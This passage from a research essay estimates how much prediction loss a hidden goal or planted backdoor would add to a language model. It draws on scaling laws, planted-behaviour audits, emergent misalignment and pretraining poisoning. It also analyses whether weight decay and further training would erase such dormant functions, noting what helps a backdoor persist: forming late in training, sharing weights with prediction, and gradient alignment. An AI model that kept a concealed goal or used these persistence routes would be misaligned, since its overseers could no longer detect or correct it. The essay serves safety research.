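Here τ measures training time, *m* is the width, ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the irreducible loss. The depth term assumes that layers reduce errors by averaging over many similar corrections. Because the number of parameters, N, grows as *m*²ℓ, a model with the best shape has a size term proportional to 1/N^(1/3), and this exponent is close to Chinchilla's. Two thirds of that term comes from limited width and one third from limited depth. Liu and Gore present the formula as a hypothesis, and their Pythia data covers too narrow a range of model sizes to test the width and depth terms well.

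With these proportions, about 0.023 of the 0.034 nats in the trillion-parameter example would come from width. If the network had the shape that Liu and Gore infer for the Chinchilla models, it would be about 17,500 dimensions wide. Reserving one dimension in every layer for a hidden function would then raise the loss by about 0.0000013 nats per token. This is more than 100 times the increase from diverting a million parameters, because one dimension of width involves over 100 million weights.

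Features that are often active could raise the loss far more. In the toy model, the loss was roughly proportional to the number of features active at once. The check in the earlier example keeps ten more features active on every token. If the same proportionality holds for the width term of the trillion-parameter model, and 100 features are normally active, the check would raise that term by a tenth, or about 0.002 nats. That is about 20 times the increase from diverting 1% of the parameters, although the check might contain very few weights. The dormant machinery in that example would add only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats.

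The estimate for the check is very uncertain. Nobody knows how many features are active at once in a real model of this size, and training could move the new directions away from the features that matter most for prediction. A feature with the same value on every token would also do less harm, because the network could subtract its effect. Even so, a goal that requires the network to keep examining its surroundings could raise prediction loss enough for training to act against it.

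## Measured costs of adding tasks, languages and goals

Scaling laws estimate how much performance a network loses to an extra function by treating the network as if it were smaller. Experiments that add a second function to a network measure the effect more directly, and most report a modest drop in performance or a modest need for more parameters. Freeing half the weights of an image classifier for three new tasks raised its error by 0.9 percentage points. A language model that covers 100 languages needs about 0.24% more parameters to take on another. Three 70-billion-parameter models with planted behaviours scored about 95% as high as the original model on instruction-following tests.

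A network uses its image-task and language abilities on many inputs. Some planted behaviours are more like a selective goal because they appear only in particular situations. But none of these experiments added a goal that requires long-range planning, and many measured accuracy or test scores, which are much coarser than log loss.

### Freeing weights for new tasks

Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, used pruning to add functions to an existing network. They started with VGG-16, an image classifier with about 134 million weights below its output layer. It had already learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of a collection called ImageNet. Their method has four steps:

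1. Delete the smallest half, or the smallest three quarters, of the weights in each layer.
2. Retrain the remaining weights briefly on the original task, then freeze them permanently.
3. Train the deleted weights on a new task. The frozen weights still take part in the computation, so the new task can use what the network already knows.
4. Delete the smallest three quarters of the new task's weights, retrain the rest and freeze them. The deleted weights are then free for the next task.

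The new tasks were to identify species of birds, models of cars and kinds of flowers. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, averaged over the possible orders of adding the tasks.

| Task | New output layer only | Half the weights freed | Three quarters freed | Separate network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.4 | 29.3 | 30.9 | 28.4 |
| Birds | 36.8 | 25.7 | 25.0 | 22.6 |
| Cars | 56.4 | 18.1 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
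| Flowers | 20.5 | 10.1 | 9.8 | 8.7 |

Freeing the first half of the weights added 0.9 points to the ImageNet error, and freeing another quarter added 1.5, so each weight in the second group added, on average, more than three times as much error. Removing the first weights also did the least damage in the pruning experiments on language models.

The new tasks needed capacity beyond the features the network had already learned from ImageNet. When Mallya and Lazebnik trained only a new output layer, the network misidentified more than half the cars. Retraining the convolutional layers, which do the earlier visual processing, produced the largest improvement. Spare weights in later layers may be of little use to a function that needs new early processing.

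Smaller networks also had spare capacity. DenseNet-121 has 8.6 million parameters, about a sixteenth as many as VGG-16, yet freeing half its weights raised its ImageNet error by only 0.04 percentage points. However, all these networks learned from about 1.3 million labelled photographs, and a language model trained on trillions of tokens has far more to store.

### Running two functions at once

PackNet runs one task at a time. Someone has to tell it which task to run, and a stored mask then switches off the weights that belong to tasks added later. With one added task, the mask takes one bit per weight, or about 17 megabytes. A hidden goal would have no such outside help, so the network itself would have to check for an opportunity while predicting and switch the goal on.

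This isn't possible when weights are freed individually, as Mallya and Lazebnik explain, because the added weights change the output of neurons that the first task depends on. The same difficulty arises when an extra function reuses scattered weights in a language model.

A network can also make room for a new task by deleting whole filters, units that each apply one set of weights and produce one output. The first task can ignore the output of any filter added later, so both tasks can run together. But deleting about 30% of the filters raised the ImageNet error to 30.7%, more than freeing half of the individual weights did. The cars task, trained in the freed filters, had an error of 34.8%, over twice its error with individually freed weights. Nearly all the deleted filters came from the last layers, which left little room for new processing in the earlier layers.

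A network trained on two tasks from the start can also perform both at once. Mallya and Lazebnik compared their method, PackNet, with an existing network trained jointly on ImageNet and Places365, a large collection of photographs of scenes. The joint network got 33.5% of ImageNet photographs wrong, 5 percentage points more than a network trained on ImageNet alone, although it was slightly better at recognizing scenes than a separate network for that task. They attribute such results partly to the difficulty of choosing how much of each collection to include. The 5-point difference therefore can't all be attributed to a shortage of capacity, but adding a second function that runs alongside the first can reduce accuracy more than PackNet's figures suggest.

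### When the network fills up

Each new task leaves fewer spare weights for the next. Mallya and Lazebnik freed half of VGG-16's weights, which made 67 million available for new tasks. The first new task used about 17 million of them and the second about 13 million, leaving 37 million. The error on the cars task was 16.0% when the network learned it first, 18.3% when it came second and 19.9% when it came third.

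De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues (2019), in *A continual learning survey*, tested longer sequences of tasks and found that early tasks can use up a network's remaining capacity. This happened with HAT, a method that learns a mask over the neurons for each task and protects the neurons that earlier tasks use. On two sequences of difficult and varied tasks, the tasks soon after the first filled the network, starting with the early layers. In one deep network, the first two tasks took over 80% of the first layer, and after the third almost none of it was left.

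Some tasks occupied more of the network than they needed. HAT includes a penalty on using many neurons. On a sequence of easier tasks, De Lange and colleagues increased this penalty until the first task left 92% of the network free instead of 64%, and accuracy on that task fell only from 52.4% to 50.0%. On a harder sequence of species-identification tasks, a stronger penalty also left over 90% of the network free, but accuracy on the first task fell from about 41% to 23%. An occupied network may therefore be full of useful computation, or it may have spread an easy task over more neurons than necessary.

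PackNet filled up more slowly because each task took 27.1% of the weights that were still free. At that rate, 3% of the weights would be free after 11 tasks, about when De Lange and colleagues considered the network full. After 40 tasks, about a dozen of its 3.5 million weights would be free.

Even so, the network learned all 40 tasks reasonably well. Each task involved distinguishing five kinds of object, and PackNet's average accuracy of 67.5% was the highest of the methods compared. De Lange and colleagues suggest that the tasks were similar enough for later ones to reuse the frozen weights. They then trained the full network on a very different task, reading the digits in photographs of house numbers. PackNet reached only 26.6% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 93.7% but overwrote most of what the network had learned before.

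A full network can therefore take on a new function that mostly uses its existing features. If the function is unfamiliar, either it works badly or the old ones get worse. A goal would be more like the first 40 tasks if it used the predictor's model of human planning, and more like the house numbers if it needed unfamiliar mechanisms.

In *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022) looked for unneeded capacity without counting weights. They limited how far an image classifier's weights could move from their starting values and how strongly each layer could amplify a change in its input. The classifier performed as well under surprisingly tight limits as without them, and roughly the same limits worked for easy and difficult tasks. This is evidence of slack in the size of the weights, but it doesn't show that a second function could use that slack.

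### Languages that share a model

Languages provide better evidence about predictors, because researchers can measure how adding languages affects log loss. In 2019, Alexis Conneau and colleagues described how a model of fixed size can perform worse in each language as it learns more of them, an effect now known as the curse of multilinguality.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured it with 774 training runs, using models with between 10 million and 8 billion parameters. They compared models trained on many languages with models of the same size trained on one. The loss in a given language followed the formula

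L = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β

where *K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens in that language. With one language, this is the Chinchilla law. The exponent φ shows how much the other languages compete for parameters, and ψ shows whether their text helps or harms.

The fitted value of φ was 0.11, so doubling the number of languages raises the size term by about 8%. The value of ψ was −0.04. A negative value means that text in other languages partly makes up for having less text in a given language.

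Longpre and colleagues then calculated what it takes to add languages without raising the loss in any of them. Covering four times as many languages requires 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, so each language needs 32% less text than before. These ratios imply the following costs for adding a single language:

| Languages already in the model | Extra parameters needed | Extra training text needed |
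|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 66% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 7% |
| 100 | 0.24% | 0.7% |

Adding one language to a trillion-parameter model with 100 languages would require about 2.4 billion extra parameters. If the model stayed the same size, the part of its loss that depends on model size would rise by about 0.11%. The Chinchilla estimate for this part is 0.034 nats, so the loss in each existing language would rise by about 0.00004 nats per token, provided that each kept the same amount of text. This calculation combines two scaling laws with different constants, so it gives only the order of magnitude.

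The formula assumes every language supplies the same amount of text, and it averages over languages that affect one another very differently. Longpre and colleagues also trained models on pairs of languages and scored how much each language helped the other. A score of zero means the second language neither helps nor harms, and a negative score means it interferes. Languages that shared a script interfered with each other less on average (−0.23) than languages with different scripts (−0.39).

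When adding languages lowers a model's quality, lack of room to represent them is probably not the main cause. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) derives conditions under which representation capacity has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. It also found that quality does decline in practice, by an amount that depends on the data, compute and evaluation method. This fits the theory of superposition, in which storing many features takes far less capacity than computing them.

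Adding languages after the main training harms performance even less. In *English is Not All You Need* (2026), Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models generally improved or stayed the same as researchers added languages to this later stage. The one clear decline was in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, whose accuracy at calling software functions rose until training covered four or five languages, then fell slightly. The original training of models like these usually includes many languages, so the later stage may mostly improve how they use what they have already learned.

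A language differs from a hidden goal in how often the network uses it. In a model trained equally on 101 languages, each accounts for about 1% of the tokens, and training gives it capacity because this lowers the loss. A language is also a very large function, with its own vocabulary and grammar, so a goal may need less than 0.24% of the parameters. However, that figure depends on how much languages share, and a goal with little in common with the rest of the network could need more capacity than its complexity suggests.

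### Models with planted behaviours

Researchers sometimes give a language model a hidden objective so that others can practise finding it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in 2025. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) followed with a larger collection of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many responses, while others, such as loyalty to a particular country, appear only when the subject comes up.

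The researchers trained a low-rank adapter of rank 64 to install each behaviour. They trained some adapters on 6,000 conversations, half of which were ordinary ones meant to preserve normal behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents describing the behaviour. An adapter of this rank on every weight matrix in the model's layers would contain about 830 million parameters, or 1.2% of the model's total. A second round of training taught the models not to admit to the behaviour. Every finished model displayed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did when tested on 50 scenarios designed to bring it out.

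To look for side effects, Sheshadri and colleagues tested three of the models on four instruction-following benchmarks. On average, they kept 95.4% of the original model's performance. The models also sometimes made up details they had no information about, went off topic or produced inappropriate content.

It is hard to tell how much of the 4.6% loss comes from the hidden behaviour itself, because the comparison is with the original Llama and so includes any damage that similar training would have done without that behaviour. Such side effects can be large. Errors in an earlier version of the training data taught some models to carry on after their answer and write the user's next message, which happened in up to 66.3% of test responses. After Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data and retrained the model, the rate fell to 0.6%, and inspection showed that the remaining cases were false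 alarms.

A shortage of capacity probably does not explain the drop of almost 5% in instruction-following scores. If the adapter's 830 million numbers had all displaced parameters used for prediction, the log loss of a 70-billion-parameter model would rise by about 0.0003 nats per token under the Chinchilla law, equivalent to losing roughly 1% of its training compute. Such a small change is unlikely to have caused the drop. More probably, the extra training shifted the model's general style of response. The adapter's size is also a poor measure of the capacity that the behaviour uses, because 64 is a rank that the researchers chose, not the smallest that works.

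One of the three models promoted itself in many ordinary responses. Its test scores are therefore weak evidence of how much a behaviour that is almost always inactive would reduce performance.

### Broad misalignment from one small adapter

Some dispositions can be instilled by training far fewer parameters. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Edward Turner and colleagues then produced the same effect with a single rank-1 adapter.

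Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with about 14 billion parameters. They trained it on risky financial advice, then asked it eight harmless questions 50 times each. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and, to exclude nonsense, its coherence score was above 50. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply soon after the training began.

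A rank-1 adapter on one of this model's matrices has about 6,000 to 19,000 trained parameters, depending on the matrix, which is at most about a millionth of the model. Rao and colleagues also produced misalignment with rank-32 adapters throughout the network, which could contain about 140 million parameters. Adapters of that rank are common in this research, and *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses them too. A typical experiment can therefore train thousands of times as many parameters as the behaviour requires.

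As with the tiny adapters trained on mathematics, the change can be small because the model already contains most of what the behaviour needs. Rao and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues, who found features for misaligned "personas" inside language models. One of these, a toxic persona, best predicted emergent misalignment. A model that has learned to predict many kinds of people can represent a careless or malicious adviser, and the adapter may make it answer as one.

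However, the strength of the effect depends on superficial features of the data. In the first experiments by Rao and colleagues, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the model's misalignment, and later bad advice could not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. These experiments may therefore partly measure a change in style.

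This disposition is also much less selective than a hidden goal. The adapter made the model give harmful answers to ordinary questions, which would increase log loss on text where a normal adviser gives good advice. A selective goal would avoid that increase, but it would need a condition for when to act, and the rank-1 experiments did not install one. The share of misaligned answers doesn't measure how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text.

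### Why planted behaviours may understate the cost

Llama and Qwen could already flatter people and give bad advice before anyone trained adapters to make them do so. Most of the trained behaviours also change only the tone or content of a reply and don't require the model to pursue an outcome over many steps. The adapters only had to control when the models did these things, so we can't use their size to estimate the capacity needed to add a goal to a predictor that lacks the planning machinery for it.

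The conditions for acting in these experiments are also easy to recognize. Sheshadri and colleagues tested their models with a prompt that called the model PRISM-4, a fictional name that training had tied to the behaviour. The models in these experiments therefore hardly had to keep checking for a real opportunity to act, and that constant checking may cause most of a goal's interference.

Benchmarks could also miss a real decline in performance. A score of 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Diverting 1% of a trillion parameters is estimated to increase loss by 0.0001 nats per token, which would almost certainly be undetectable in such a score, but training might still select against the function.

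In all these experiments, the extra function also had its own training signal. PackNet trained the freed weights on labelled cars, the multilingual models learned from text in every language, and the adapters learned from examples of the behaviour. Gradient descent could optimize weights for the new function and, in jointly trained models, adjust the rest of the network to accommodate it. A goal that never improves prediction would not be optimized in this way. It might use capacity wastefully or interfere with features that a trained function would have avoided, so its cost could be higher than these experiments suggest. It might also never form, since the low cost of adding a function through deliberate training is no evidence that the function would appear without it.

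### The missing experiment

The most direct way to measure how much an added goal worsens prediction would be to train matched models from scratch, with and without the goal, at several sizes, and compare their log loss on ordinary text. The language experiments by Longpre and colleagues share much of this design, since they compare the loss of equal-sized models with and without extra languages across a wide range of sizes. Longpre and colleagues found that adding languages increases loss less in larger models. But a new language brings a lot of its own text, which can also improve prediction in other languages, while a hidden goal would bring neither benefit.

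For a goal, each size would need at least three kinds of training run. All would use the same ordinary text in the same order:

- The first would train only on that text.
- The second would add examples that teach the goal and the condition for acting on it.
- The third would add the same number of examples without the goal, to show how much of any difference comes from extra training alone.

Researchers would then measure the loss on new text where the goal should stay inactive. They would also have to confirm that the model pursues the goal when the condition holds, because a model that had failed to learn the goal would seem to carry it without any increase in loss. They could vary the goal to separate the possible causes of an increase. The trigger could be a keyword or a difficult judgement about the situation, and the goal could reuse skills that the text already teaches or require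 a method of planning found nowhere in the text.

Small models are the practical place to start measuring how much an extra function raises loss. Under the Chinchilla law, a function that took up 1% of a 100-million-parameter model would raise its loss by about 0.0026 nats. That is close to the standard deviation of 0.0027 nats that Ajroldi and colleagues measured between runs of a 50-million-parameter model. With that much variation, it would take about nine runs with the function and nine without to make the expected difference twice its standard error. A billion-parameter model would need about 40 runs of each kind if the function still took up 1% of its parameters, or about 4,000 if the function stayed at a million parameters. Starting matched runs from the same random weights might reduce the variation, unless small differences between them grew during training.

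The trend across model sizes would be more informative than the increase in loss in any one model. If adding a function raises loss about as much as removing the parameters it occupies, the increase from a goal that occupies a million parameters should shrink by a factor of about 22 each time the model becomes ten times larger. A slower decline would suggest that the goal's constantly active parts were interfering with prediction. In that case, the tiny increases that scaling laws predict for very large models would be too low.

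## Whether training preserves a function it does not use

A function can disappear during training even if it takes up almost no capacity. If it never affects the training loss, gradient descent does nothing to maintain it, and weight decay keeps shrinking any weights that serve no other purpose. With common settings, about 19% of such a weight remains after 100,000 training steps and almost nothing after a million. A goal mostly avoids this decay if it mainly reuses weights that prediction needs, helps prediction slightly, or forms late in training. Researchers have planted conditional behaviours that survived later training, but that training was far shorter than pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text.

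### How fast an unused weight shrinks

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, analyze AdamW, long the standard optimizer for language models. At step *t*, it changes a weight *w* by the rule

*w*ₜ = (1 − ηₜλ) *w*ₜ₋₁ − ηₜ*u*ₜ

where ηₜ is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, and *u*ₜ is a recent average of the weight's gradient divided by the gradient's recent typical size. If the weight never affects the loss, *u* is zero, and each step simply multiplies the weight by 1 − ηₜλ. Since ln(1 − *x*) is close to −*x* for small *x*, the weight after *T* steps is

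*w*_T ≈ *w*₀ exp(−λ Σ ηₜ)

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the learning rate falls along a cosine curve from 0.0003 to 0.00003, averaging 0.000165. The weight then loses an average of 0.00165% of its size per step, so it halves about every 42,000 steps. After 100,000 steps, 19% of it remains (e^(−1.65)), and after a million steps, less than a ten-millionth remains (e^(−16.5)).

The rate at which an unused function fades doesn't depend on how many weights it has. A switch made of 13 weights that serve no other purpose fades as quickly as a mechanism made of ten million.

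### What published training recipes imply

These settings are realistic. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes 0.1 as a kind of default for λ in pretraining. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the same value, and its learning rate averages about 0.00018 over the schedule. A million steps is also plausible, since the token count and batch size in *Olmo 3* (2025) imply about 1.4 million steps for the 7-billion-parameter model.

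Recipes still differ greatly in their total decay, as the table shows by applying the formula to four of them. For Llama 3 405B, the learning rates come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and λ = 0.1 is the value Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues assume in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) gives the full schedule for OLMo-1B. The other two recipes come from *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which used a constant learning rate after a short warm-up, and *Bielik 11B v3* (2026). The last three columns show how much of a private weight remains at the end of training, depending on when the function formed.

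| Model | λ | Average rate | Steps | Formed at the start | Formed halfway | Formed with 10% left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 0.1 | 0.00004 | 1,200,000 | 0.8% | 40% | 98% |
| OLMo-1B | 0.1 | 0.00022 | 477,000 | 0.003% | 8% | 81% |
| 1B reasoning model | 0.033 | 0.0004 | 95,000 | 28% | 53% | 88% |
| Bielik 11B v3 | 0.1 | 0.000017 | 270,000 | 63% | 85% | 98% |

Whether an unused function survives training depends as much on when it forms as on the training recipe. Llama 3's learning rate ends at a hundredth of its peak, so weight decay has almost stopped by the last tenth of the run. A goal that forms late, once the model is capable enough to represent it, could therefore keep nearly all the weights that only it uses.

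Longer training should erase unused early functions more thoroughly, at least if developers choose the weight decay that gives the lowest loss. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, measured the best value of 1/(ηλ), which is roughly the number of recent steps whose updates still shape the weights. The best value was about the length of the whole run at one token per parameter, but only about 1% of the run at 1,000 tokens per parameter. In the longer run, practically nothing would remain of a weight that had been unused since the start.

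Developers could also increase the weight decay. With λ at 0.5, the 19% in the worked example falls to 0.03%. Han and colleagues found that at 20 tokens per parameter, values of λ between 0.5 and 1.0 gave a lower loss than 0.1. At 140 tokens per parameter, however, 0.1 gave a lower loss than 0.3 or 1.0, so stronger decay would make a heavily trained model predict slightly worse.

A proposed change to the decay rule would preserve more of a function that forms late in training. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, multiplies the decay at each step by the ratio of the current learning rate to its peak. With this change, his largest model, which has about 930 million parameters, reached the same loss in 30% fewer steps. If the learning rate in that run followed a cosine curve, a private weight that formed with 10% of the run left would keep 15% of its size under the usual rule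 and 81% under the new one. If developers adopt the new rule to train faster, decay will offer less protection against late functions.

Weight decay also may not apply to every part of a network. The reasoning model's recipe applies none to the embeddings, the weights that turn each token into a list of numbers. The embedding of a token that never appears in training could therefore stay unchanged throughout the run. That would help preserve a goal triggered by a keyword, but not one that requires the model to judge a situation.

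### Private links and shared machinery

Weight decay also shrinks the weights that a goal shares with prediction, such as those that model people's plans, but the gradient restores them because prediction uses them. Only the weights used solely for the goal keep shrinking, mainly those that encode the condition for acting and link it to the output.

Even so, losing the private part can be enough to disable the goal. If the signal passes through two private weights in a row, each at 19% of its original size, only 3.7% gets through. A neuron with a threshold can fail sooner. Suppose a neuron adds two features and activates when the sum exceeds 1.5. If decay shrinks the input weights but not the threshold, the neuron stops responding once the weights have lost a quarter of their size, which takes about 17,000 steps at the average rate in the worked example. If decay shrinks the threshold in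 the same proportion, the neuron still responds to the same inputs, but more weakly.

These figures slightly overstate the damage when the other weights are shrinking too. Many networks rescale their activations in each layer, and Wang and Aitchison note that in a fully scale-invariant network, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the output unchanged. The damage in such a network depends on the size of the private weights relative to the rest. In Apte's run with ordinary decay, the average weight size peaked early and then fell steadily, so a private weight would have shrunk somewhat less relative to the others than in absolute terms.

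Training can also break an unused function without shrinking its weights. The directions that represent features change during training, and the parts of the network that help prediction adjust to match. Connections that serve only the unused function get no such correction, so they may end up reading the wrong features.

Training doesn't necessarily reuse the abandoned capacity for prediction. Even if doing so would greatly reduce the loss, gradient descent can reclaim the capacity only if a small change in the weights already lowers the loss. A neuron that outputs zero on all training text has no gradient, so training can't use it until some other change makes it active. An unused function may therefore decay slowly even where its weights could have improved prediction.

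### Functions that help a little, or only add noise

Training is much more likely to preserve a function that helps prediction slightly, because AdamW divides each gradient by its typical size, so a weak but consistent gradient can have a substantial effect. Decay and a steady update balance when the weight's size equals the update divided by the decay coefficient λ. With λ = 0.1, keeping a weight at 0.02 takes an average update of only 0.002, which means an average gradient about a five-hundredth of its typical variation between batches. AdamW amplifies extremely small gradients less, because it adds a small constant to the divisor.

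The same amplification works against a function that slightly harms prediction, such as a trigger with frequent false alarms.

A function can also affect the loss at random without helping or harming on average, in which case its weights do not fade to zero. If the gradient is pure noise, independent from batch to batch, each weight wanders with a typical size of √(η/2λ), or about 0.03 at the average rate in the worked example. This is larger than the weight of 0.02 that the steady update maintained, so a function that depends on the exact values of its private weights would lose those values. A consistent gradient spread over many weights could still preserve a useful function, because random errors in different weights partly cancel out.

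Apte reports that Muon has increasingly replaced AdamW as the main optimizer since 2025. Muon updates a whole matrix at once and gives every direction present in the recent gradient the same strength. A single weight with no gradient can therefore still move if the other weights in its row and column have gradients. Under Muon, the simple shrinkage formula applies only to larger private blocks, such as all the weights into a neuron that never activates.

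### Decay and circuit efficiency

Experiments on grokking show a related competition between functions. In grokking, a small network first memorizes its training examples and performs badly on new ones, then suddenly learns a general rule much later in training. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attributed the switch largely to weight decay. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, so a circuit that needs weights twice as large to produce the same output has four times the penalty. Once the network has learned both circuits, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the efficient one and weakening the other.

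Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. Memorizing more examples required larger weights to produce the same logits, while the general rule required the same weights however many examples there were. Below a critical number of examples, memorizing should therefore require smaller weights than the rule. The researchers took networks that had learned the general rule and continued training them on a small subset of the same examples. The networks went back to memorizing, and their accuracy on new examples collapsed. The rule still gave the right answer on every example in the subset, so training does not always preserve a function, even one that gets every training example right.

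An extra function that never affects the output is the extreme case of inefficiency, since it adds to the weight norm without contributing useful logits. But the comparison with grokking is limited, because the two circuits in grokking do the same job and one can replace the other, while no other circuit does the job of a dormant goal.

Later experiments only partly support the role of weight decay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) trained ten networks on modular arithmetic at each of several weight decay strengths, λ. All ten grokked at λ = 0.1, after an average of 12,700 steps, and at λ = 1, after an average of 2,100. None grokked within the experiment at 0.01 or below, and none grokked at 5.0 because the decay was too strong.

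Other researchers produced grokking without decay. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks learned general rules while their weights grew. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) attributes grokking to the size of each update relative to the weights, which decay increases by shrinking the weights. In its experiments, regularly rescaling the weights to their original size let networks generalize quickly and consistently without strong decay. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reviews further cases against a simple account based on weight size. In the theoretical model of *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), grokking can also occur without decay.

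Varma and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their explanation was incomplete for this reason, and suggested that gradient descent itself also tends to favour efficient circuits. The dispute doesn't affect the shrinkage formula, which follows directly from the update rule, but it means that an unused function might not survive even with weight decay turned off.

### Forgetting under continued training

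Language models also forget things that later text does not reinforce. Bordt and colleagues planted questions from standard tests in the training text of a 124-million-parameter model, some of them 144 times. At first, the model did much better on these questions than on similar ones it had not seen. This advantage disappeared after the model trained on enough new text.

They then added test questions, each repeated four times, to the training data of OLMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, which raised its average score by 17 percentage points. After 25,000 more steps on ordinary text, 87% of that gain was gone. At the average rate in the worked example, decay alone would shrink a private weight by only a third in that time. Accuracy need not fall in proportion to weight size, but controlled tests on the small model also showed that forgetting was faster than decay alone would predict, and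 that it happened even without decay. Training on new text evidently overwrites old information, in addition to any loss from decay.

Whether a model keeps a function it doesn't use depends partly on what it trains on next. When Bordt and colleagues trained the small model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, it never completely forgot the planted questions. It also remembered questions best when they appeared at intervals throughout training. An extra function that ordinary text occasionally reinforces could therefore last much longer than one that stays unused.

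Larger models may forget more slowly. OLMo-7B has 5.9 times as many parameters as OLMo-1B, and it needed about 5.9 times as much text to forget the same share of memorized questions. If this pattern continued, a trillion-parameter model would need about 145 times as much text as OLMo-7B, but that is a long extrapolation from two models. A goal built mostly from shared machinery might also be harder to overwrite than memorized questions.

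### Conditional behaviours that survive later training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) used 0.1% of the pretraining data to teach models a behaviour tied to a trigger. The models then went through the ordinary post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, including training on example answers, preferences between answers, and problems with checkable solutions.

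One way of writing the planted text produced a behaviour that survived all these stages, for both triggers tested and in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A second way, based on demonstrations, produced a much weaker behaviour. Without the trigger, the models showed the behaviour in at most 0.06% of samples. Their average benchmark score stayed within one percentage point of the unmodified models' score, so ordinary tests did not reveal the behaviour.

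The trigger had little effect straight after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the chat format in which they would later receive it. Post-training taught them this format, so later training can complete a dormant function as well as remove it.

Further training does not reliably preserve an unused function. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) planted behaviours in models that use software tools, then fine-tuned the models further. Some behaviours disappeared, some partly survived, some persisted and some took a different route. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) used low-rank adapters to plant useful conditional behaviours, which often survived further training on similar data but weakened when the new data differed more. The models then usually responded less to the trigger, but they did not start showing the behaviour without it.

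A planted behaviour can last longer if the same weights serve ordinary tasks. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* describes a 2026 method that makes such behaviour more persistent by aligning its gradients with those for normal tasks, so that later training on those tasks helps to maintain it. An attacker can arrange this overlap, but a goal that arose by chance would have the same protection only if its weights happened to overlap with useful ones.

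### Why surviving fine-tuning is a weak test

Post-training is usually much shorter than pretraining. The 1-billion-parameter model in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* had 95,368 steps of pretraining, then 1,679 of fine-tuning and up to 3,000 of reinforcement learning. Even at the decay and average learning rate in the worked example, a private weight would keep 93% of its value through the last two stages.

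In practice, fine-tuning often uses even less weight decay. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets λ to zero for this stage, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* sets it to a ten-millionth. At these settings, decay would barely weaken an unused function. Any other weakening would have to come from training on the new data, which typically cover a much narrower range of text than the pretraining data and so may never change the weights involved.

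The poisoning experiment doesn't fill this gap, because the planted text supplied a gradient for the behaviour during pretraining, and only post-training tested whether the behaviour could last without one. A direct test would plant a conditional behaviour early in pretraining, remove every example of it, and continue for hundreds of thousands of steps on ordinary text with the usual decay. Researchers could also vary when the examples end, since the formula predicts that a behaviour should fade far more if its examples end early in the run than if they end near its close. They could also compare a behaviour built from skills that ordinary text exercises with one that needs its own mechanisms. If both faded at the same rate, sharing would offer less protection than the argument about private links suggests.
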